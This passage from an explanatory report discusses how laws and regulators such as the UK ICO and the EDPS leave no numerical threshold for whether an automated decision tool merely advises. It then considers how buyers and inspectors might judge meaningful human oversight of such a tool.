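No law seems to set a numerical threshold for deciding whether a system only advises. New York City's test comes closest, but it is based on the weight given to a score, not the score's measured effect. In the UK, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), as amended in 2025, defines a solely automated decision by police and other law-enforcement bodies as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Neither that definition nor the similar rules for employers include a number.

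Regulators' guidance doesn't set a pass mark either. The ICO's draft lists criteria, such as a reviewer's training and authority, but doesn't say how often a reviewer should disagree with the system. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice, but ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming in mid-November. The EDPS checklist is the closest to a recent audit standard for human oversight, but it has no pass mark, and the EDPS says it isn't designed for formal compliance assessments.

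A single cut-off for influence would be hard to defend, because an accurate tool ought to change some decisions. A buyer can set its own limits, such as a minimum catch rate and a minimum share of low-ranked files that staff must open. It should write these limits into the pilot agreement before seeing any results, while neither side knows which limits would favour it.

An inspector has to judge the evidence as a whole. If staff never open the low-ranked files, the tool is making those decisions, and the inspector doesn't need to measure its influence to show this. If staff read every file, have time to do so and sometimes overrule the tool for good reasons, the tool could still be only advising, even with an influence of 12 points. Between those cases, two competent inspectors could reach different conclusions from the same figures.
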